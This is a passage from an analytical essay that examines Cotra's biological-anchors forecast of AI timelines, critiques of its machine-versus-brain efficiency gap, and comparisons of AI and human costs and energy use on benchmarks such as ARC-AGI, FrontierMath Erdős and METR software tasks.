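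Cotra used Christiano's gaps again for the hypothesis that training a model takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32. She gave this hypothesis a weight of only 5 percent. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in those 32 years, or about a billion seconds.

She thought the brain's FLOP per second was somewhat like the energy an organ uses while it runs, whereas the lifetime total was more like the energy needed to make the organ. She reports that Christiano found a gap of 3 to 5 orders of magnitude for manufacturing and 1 to 3 for running. This was one of her reasons for raising the lifetime estimate by more than a factor of ten. Another was that existing AI systems needed far more data than a person gets in a lifetime. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years. She settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a factor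 of 1,000.

Steven Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), objects that this counts the inefficiency of human technology twice. Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into FLOP on a computer. Byrnes estimates that a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would draw about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Multiplying that by another 1,000, on the grounds that artifacts are generally that much less efficient than organisms, would give 200 megawatts. But the chip's inefficiency would already account for much of the gap that the extra factor was supposed to represent.

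The objection is right about energy, but a computer can also waste FLOP. A program may take ten times as many steps as it needs, however much energy each step uses, and Carlsmith's conversion doesn't account for that. So the part of the adjustment for the program could still be legitimate.

Byrnes expects the error to go the other way, with a machine needing much less computation than a simulated brain. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate the transistors of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, if a circuit of 30 neurons only produces a regular wave, a programmer can replace it with one line of code. His argument assumes that researchers will discover and understand a learning algorithm like the brain's, an assumption Cotra did not make. He also makes an exception for the earliest, hastily built implementations, which are the ones that the claim about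 first versions covers.

### Why should the gap be constant?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has called the argument crazy. He sees no obvious mechanism that would keep the gap between natural and artificial designs roughly constant across domains at a given time, and he considers Christiano's eight-page comparison very small and fragile support for such a pattern.

Shah sketches a theory that could supply the mechanism. Evolution and human engineering both search for good designs, and both may still be far from the best ones. If so, the quality of what each finds might depend mainly on how many of the possible designs it has searched, which he calls its optimization power. The gap between evolution's designs and engineers' designs would then depend on the difference in their optimization power at the time, and would be about the same for an eye as for a brain. This could hold only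 for qualities that evolution selected for and engineers tried to improve.

The search model of McNerney and colleagues shows what else the theory needs. In that model, costs after *t* attempts are proportional to *t*^(−1/(*γd*)), and a larger *γd* means that a technology is harder to improve. If evolution has made *R* times as many attempts as engineers have, the gap between their designs is

*R*^(1/(*γd*)).

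Suppose *R* is a million for every task. If *γd* is 3, the gap is a factor of 100, which is close to what Christiano found. If *γd* is 2, the gap is 1,000, and if *γd* is 6, it is 10. So even when the difference in optimization power is the same for every task, the gap is constant only if the tasks are about equally hard to search.

The theory also fails when either design is close to its limit. A solar panel that captures a fifth of the energy in sunlight can improve at most fivefold, so further searching could not make it 100 times as efficient.

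Shah suggests several ways to test the pattern. Someone would first have to state which measures it covers, precisely enough for others to apply the rule. They would also have to explain why Cotra's main estimates match the size of a brain to the size of a network rather than a lifetime of learning to a training run. More examples and better estimates would help. Researchers could also repeat the comparison for the technology of 1950 or 2000. If the gap was roughly the same across domains at each date, the chosen measures must have improved at similar rates.

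The available evidence on that last test is discouraging. Experience curves fall at very different rates for different products, and Christiano's notes suggest uneven progress. He thought processors had improved about a thousandfold since 2000, but found little sign that camera sensors had improved between 2003 and 2008. The comparison is only suggestive because the periods differ in length.

Shah does not blame Open Philanthropy for leaving this work undone. It would have taken a lot of effort from people who had more important research to do, and he says he would probably have made a similar decision.

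### Different ways of using a resource

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected more generally that a machine and an organism can use the same resource so differently that knowing how much one needs barely helps us estimate how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky thought the number of operations a brain performs was no better a guide, because researchers could find a way to build AI that used computation quite differently.

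If he is right, a better estimate of the typical gap wouldn't help. The ratio between the efficiencies of an aircraft engine and a bird's muscles need not apply to any other pair of machine and organism.

One reply is that computation limits AI progress, whereas a supply of 20 watts never did. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes computation as the key bottleneck in Cotra's framework. Alexander found in a later review that improvement since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as Cotra expected. This supports her choice of resource, but it doesn't show that the amount a brain uses predicts the amount a machine needs. Two factories may both produce more when they receive more steel, even if one needs a hundred times as much steel as the other for the same output.

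Another reply, from an online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, is that engineers do not search independently of evolution. Some AI researchers have studied the brain and copied parts of it, which makes similar designs more likely. If they copied it completely, its use of computation would obviously be relevant. Copying is therefore a reason to look at the brain. But it could also make the gap between AI and the brain unlike the gap for machines that resemble organisms much less, such as dialysis machines, so it is not a reason to apply the ratio between a dialysis machine and a kidney to AI.

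In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Cotra's colleague Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but still finds the method useful for setting limits. Cotra thought there was about a 90 percent chance that training would take no more computation than her estimate based on all of animal evolution, which has a median of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Setting an upper limit doesn't require a precise gap between brains and machines, so this defence of the wider forecast relies less on the clustering claim.

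### The forecast six years later

Cotra's original forecast put the median date for transformative AI in the 2050s. Alexander notes that by 2026 most forecasters expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He attributes most of the error to underestimating the growth of effective compute, especially from algorithmic progress. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year. Epoch estimated the annual gain at about 200 percent.

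Cotra based her assumption mainly on a paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. She expected slower progress on a transformative model because nobody could yet measure progress on that task directly. She said this was the part of her model she had studied least. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

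This error in the growth rate mattered more than the factor of ten for the brain. Alexander says effective compute has to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude. That would take about 21.6 years at the assumed rate, but only 11.7 at the observed rate. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

Yudkowsky also predicted that a new approach to AI would make the calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks this had not happened by February 2026. But he thinks Yudkowsky was basically right to argue that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra expected, either because existing methods succeeded quickly or because somebody found better ones.

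None of this tests whether the brain was a good guide to how much computation AI needs. The corrected date of 2030 is also a forecast, and it depends on the same assumptions about the brain as the original. Even if transformative AI arrived in 2030, it would not confirm the factor of ten, because removing the factor would move the forecast by less than two years at the observed rate of growth.

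## Whether the first AI systems to match people fit the pattern

AI systems have recently matched people at some tasks, so we can test the argument by comparing what AI systems and people cost at those tasks. Developers usually charge for a model by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word, so the dollar cost of a task is easier to find than the computation or energy it takes. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes two common measures: the score a model reaches on a generous budget, and the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score. To compare costs at parity, we need the second measure, with the fixed score set to the human score.

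### Puzzles that became cheap

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 5 percent of them in 2024. That December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 unpublished puzzles. According to its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model scored 75.7 percent when it generated six answers per puzzle and 87.5 percent when it generated 1,024.

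ARC Prize now estimates that the two runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so the model cost about 5 times as much as a person in the first run and 900 times as much in the second.

These estimates have changed a lot because OpenAI never sold this version, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from other models' prices. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gave the original cost as $6,677 for six answers to each of 400 public puzzles, which implies about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a much more expensive model. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported the resulting cost as about $200 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The table applies each price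 to the tokens the preview used on the unpublished puzzles.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, six answers | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 | About $20 | About $3,400 |
| March 2025 | About $600 | About $200 | About $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The preview cost more than a person at any of these prices. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98 percent at $0.52 per puzzle, a result that ARC Prize verified. That is a fiftieth of the cost of the preview's cheaper run and about a tenth of the cost of a person.

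Comparing costs at the same score is fairer. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 percent at $0.493 per puzzle, so the cost of reaching that score fell by a factor of about 50 in eleven months. The post compares the $0.493 with the $200 estimate, which makes the fall look about eight times as large.

Like Fermi's reactor, the preview was a demonstration rather than a product, and much of its waste was deliberate. Generating 1,024 answers instead of six took about 170 times as many tokens and roughly halved the errors. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* describes this as applying nearly the maximum resources to the test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 53 percent at its medium setting, according to The Decoder.

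Whether the preview was also the first system to match people depends on the human score used for comparison. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University found that online participants solved about 64 percent of a public set of these puzzles on average. By that standard, the preview's cheaper run had already surpassed people. But if matching people means scoring 98 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first system to do so, then the first system to match people cost a tenth as much as a person.

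A cheaper rival also existed in December 2024, when a large combination of low-cost competition entries could score 81 percent on another private set, according to ARC Prize. Those programs were built for this one test, so they are narrower than o3, but they suggest that even here the first success didn't have to be expensive. Published rankings, however, can leave out the most wasteful systems, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does by showing only those that cost less than $10,000 to run.

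### Open problems on a budget

In September 2026 Epoch AI released a much harder test, a set of 68 mathematical conjectures with no known solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from problems that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

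Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. The model had solved two problems in the benchmark run for about $20,000. Across all attempts, it solved five for more than $220,000, which raised the cost per solved problem from about $10,000 to about $44,000.

The fourteen successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Together they cost less than $4,600, about 2 percent of the total, and nearly all the money was spent on failed attempts.

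The $20,000 figure for the benchmark run is probably too low. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that OpenAI had not yet published a price for GPT-6 Astra, so their software used another model's price. The real price was about twice as high, and failed attempts cost $545 to $572 instead of stopping at $300. At those prices, the run must have cost about $37,000. The model also solved a third problem for $405, but they left it out of the score because it was over budget.

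Nobody had solved these problems before, so there is no human cost to compare. If a mathematician costs $100,000 a year, $10,000 pays for about five weeks of work and $44,000 for about five months. Bloom chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and most had received a lot of attention for decades. GPT-6 Astra doesn't look wasteful compared with that much human work on problems this hard, but it does look barely feasible, since it solved only 2 of 68 problems on the fixed budget and other recent models solved none.

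Having to write proofs in Lean also adds to the cost. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A system could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI doesn't list the costs of solutions from outside its own tests.

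### When the first success is already cheap

For some tasks, the first AI system to match people cost much less than they did. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model was the first to outscore experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. If o1 used 10,000 tokens on a question, at $60 per million, the answer cost 60 cents. An expert paid $60 an hour would have to answer in 36 seconds to be as cheap.

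The broadest evidence comes from software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared AI models with people on tasks that took people from seconds to hours. It valued human work at $143.61 an hour, the average pay of a mid-level engineer at Google. More than 80 percent of the models' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost.

That figure leaves out failed runs, which were most of the cost in the Erdős tests. It also includes successes at easy tasks that earlier models could already do, so it doesn't describe first versions alone. To allow for failure, let *c* be the cost of an attempt, *s* the cost of checking it, *w* the cost of having a person do the task, and *p* the model's chance of success. If a person takes over whenever the model fails, trying the model first saves money on average when

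*c* + *s* < *p w*.

METR's own programmers took an average of 3.5 minutes to check a model's attempt to fix a problem in their code, so each check costs about $8.40 at that wage. A 20-minute fix costs about $48 by hand, so a model that succeeds half the time is worth trying if an attempt costs less than about $15.50. But a five-minute fix costs only about $12 by hand, so the same model is not worth trying even if it runs for free. For small jobs, the minimum may depend more on reliability and checking than on the price of computation.

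Whether a model costs less than a person also depends on which person does the work. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's programmers to fix the same problems, because they didn't know the code. A model could therefore be much cheaper than a contractor but more expensive than the person who wrote the program.

Models also cost more near the limit of what they can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart to estimate what models cost per hour of human work, dividing the cost of an attempt by the time a person would need for the task. At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. But GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks.

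A first version is by definition near that limit, so Ord's figures for long tasks are more relevant than the average for successful runs. The table compares the long-task figures with the ARC-AGI-1 results.

| System and task | Machine | Person | Machine's cost relative to a person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1, 1,024 answers | $4,560 per puzzle | $5 | 900 times |
| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1, six answers | $26 per puzzle | $5 | 5 times |
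| o3, software tasks of 1.5 hours | $350 per hour of human work | $120 | 3 times |
| GPT-5, software tasks of 2 hours | $120 per hour of human work | $120 | Equal |
| Grok 4, its longest software tasks | $13 per hour of human work | $120 | One-ninth |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | $0.52 per puzzle | $5 | One-tenth |

The software figures are costs per attempt, and the models failed about half the time, so the cost per success is roughly twice as high. Ord also warns that METR estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and that these estimates could be several times too high. Even so, the ratios span nearly four orders of magnitude. Not all of these systems were the first to match people, but the table doesn't support the clustering claim. It doesn't directly test Cotra's factor of ten, which concerns computation rather than dollars.

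A system can also be cheaper than people for a small job and more expensive for a larger version of the same job. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) tested AI agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human programmers need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR estimated that the agents were better value than people only up to a budget of zero to $3,000, depending on the model. The best agent could therefore match people at a speed-up of about 1.2 percent, but not 10 percent. Running experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most attempts, so cheaper tokens alone would not have changed the result much.

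### Training or search as the binding requirement

The cost of the first success depends partly on how developers achieve it. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability *q* of success, and the system can recognise a correct answer. It then needs 1/*q* attempts on average, which is a thousand when *q* is 0.001 and two when *q* is 0.5. Training that raises *q* from 0.001 to 0.5 therefore makes a solution 500 times cheaper, even if the price per token stays the same.

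A developer who will pay for a thousand attempts can succeed while *q* is still very low, but the first version will then cost about as much as the developer is prepared to spend. The preview of o3 came close to this. If a developer will pay for only one or two attempts, it has to wait for better training, so the first version is cheap to run. Training is then the hardest requirement to meet, and the running cost could be almost anything below what users will pay.

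This helps explain METR's software results. METR pointed out that if extra computation improved the models' work, they could use much more of it and still be cheaper than people. Developers had evidently been building models with running costs well below the most that customers would accept.

Few cases depend on training or search alone. ARC Prize thought that GPT-4 could not have matched o3's score with any amount of extra computation, so o3 needed better training as well as many attempts. As with the historical cases, anyone testing the pattern fairly would have to identify the binding requirement in advance. For AI, that means predicting whether a capability will first come from training or from search, and how much somebody will spend on the search.

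### What happens to prices afterwards

The cost of reaching a given test score falls quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three tests. They estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that were better or cheaper than their predecessors.

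For GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of about 5 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. For AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell by a factor of about 12, with an interval of 5 to 26. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, was also about 5, but it used only 13 data points and its interval includes a small price increase.

Prices can fall because sellers cut their profits, even if the models don't become more efficient. To limit this effect, Gundlach and colleagues separately analyzed models anyone can download and run. They also adjusted for falling hardware prices, and attributed the remaining improvement, a factor of about 3 a year, to better algorithms. The price of high scores fell much faster than that of low ones. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the best group of models and 1.7 for the worst. This fits the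 claim that new technologies tend to start out inefficient, because the newest capabilities seem to leave the most room for savings.

Running whichever model held the record on these tests nevertheless became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. If each token costs a tenth as much but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant.

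Other estimates of the fall in prices differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, which found that token prices for a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. That analysis started earlier, included fewer models and counted the price per token. A newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens to answer the same question, so the fall in the price per token can exaggerate the saving.

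Ord draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the rising cost of the best models. He thinks practical uses of AI agents will lag further and further behind what the agents can do at any price. His data are limited, since he compared a handful of models and didn't plot their costs against their release dates.

The lag depends on how expensive the first version is. If it costs three times as much as a person, and prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it becomes competitive in about six to eight months. If it costs 900 times as much, the wait is three to four years. ARC-AGI-1 took only a little over a year, so an average rate can be a poor guide to one task. Each tripling of the initial cost relative to a person adds six to eight months to the wait, so Ord could still be right about the growing lag even if each capability becomes cheaper after it appears.

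### Energy per task

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, consists of small games whose rules the solver has to discover by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. The model may still have used far more energy than a person to choose each action.

For short answers, models already compare well with brains on energy use. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. A brain running at 20 watts uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person needed ten minutes to write the same answer, their brain would use 12,000 joules, about 14 times as much.

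When a model reasons at length, it can use more energy than a person instead of less. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical GPT-4o reply of 500 tokens took about 0.3 watt-hours, or roughly 2 joules per token. At that rate, the preview of o3 would have used about 700,000 joules per puzzle when it generated six answers and 120 million when it generated 1,024. If a person takes five minutes per puzzle, their brain uses 6,000 joules, so the model would have used about 120 times as much energy with six answers and 20,000 times as much with 1,024. The lower ratio is within the range Christiano thought typical of machines, and the higher one is far above it.

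Gemini 3.1 Pro probably used more energy than a brain too, although it cost less than a person. At about $12 per million tokens, $0.52 buys around 43,000 tokens. Generating them would take roughly 90,000 joules, or 15 times as much as the brain. Energy per token varies between models, so these estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. People are expensive for reasons other than energy. The human body runs on about 80 watts, which would cost about a cent an hour as electricity, while an hour's wage may be $50 or more.

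Counting the energy used in training can change whether an AI system appears less efficient than a person. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts. That is about 22 gigawatt-hours, excluding the rest of the data centre's energy use, or roughly 6,000 times what a human brain uses in 20 years. Training adds about 78,000 joules per task if the model performs a billion tasks, but only 78 joules if it performs a trillion.

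A fair comparison also includes the energy a person's brain uses during the years of learning. Suppose somebody spends 20 years learning and then does 480,000 ten-minute tasks over a 40-year career. The years of learning add about 26,000 joules to each task, for a total of about 38,000. A model that took as much energy to train as Llama and used 864 joules per task would need about two billion tasks before its average energy per task, including training, fell below the person's. ChatGPT was receiving more than two billion prompts a day in 2025, though many of them asked for much less than ten minutes of work. If the model did only ten million tasks, it would use about 200 times as much energy per task as the person.
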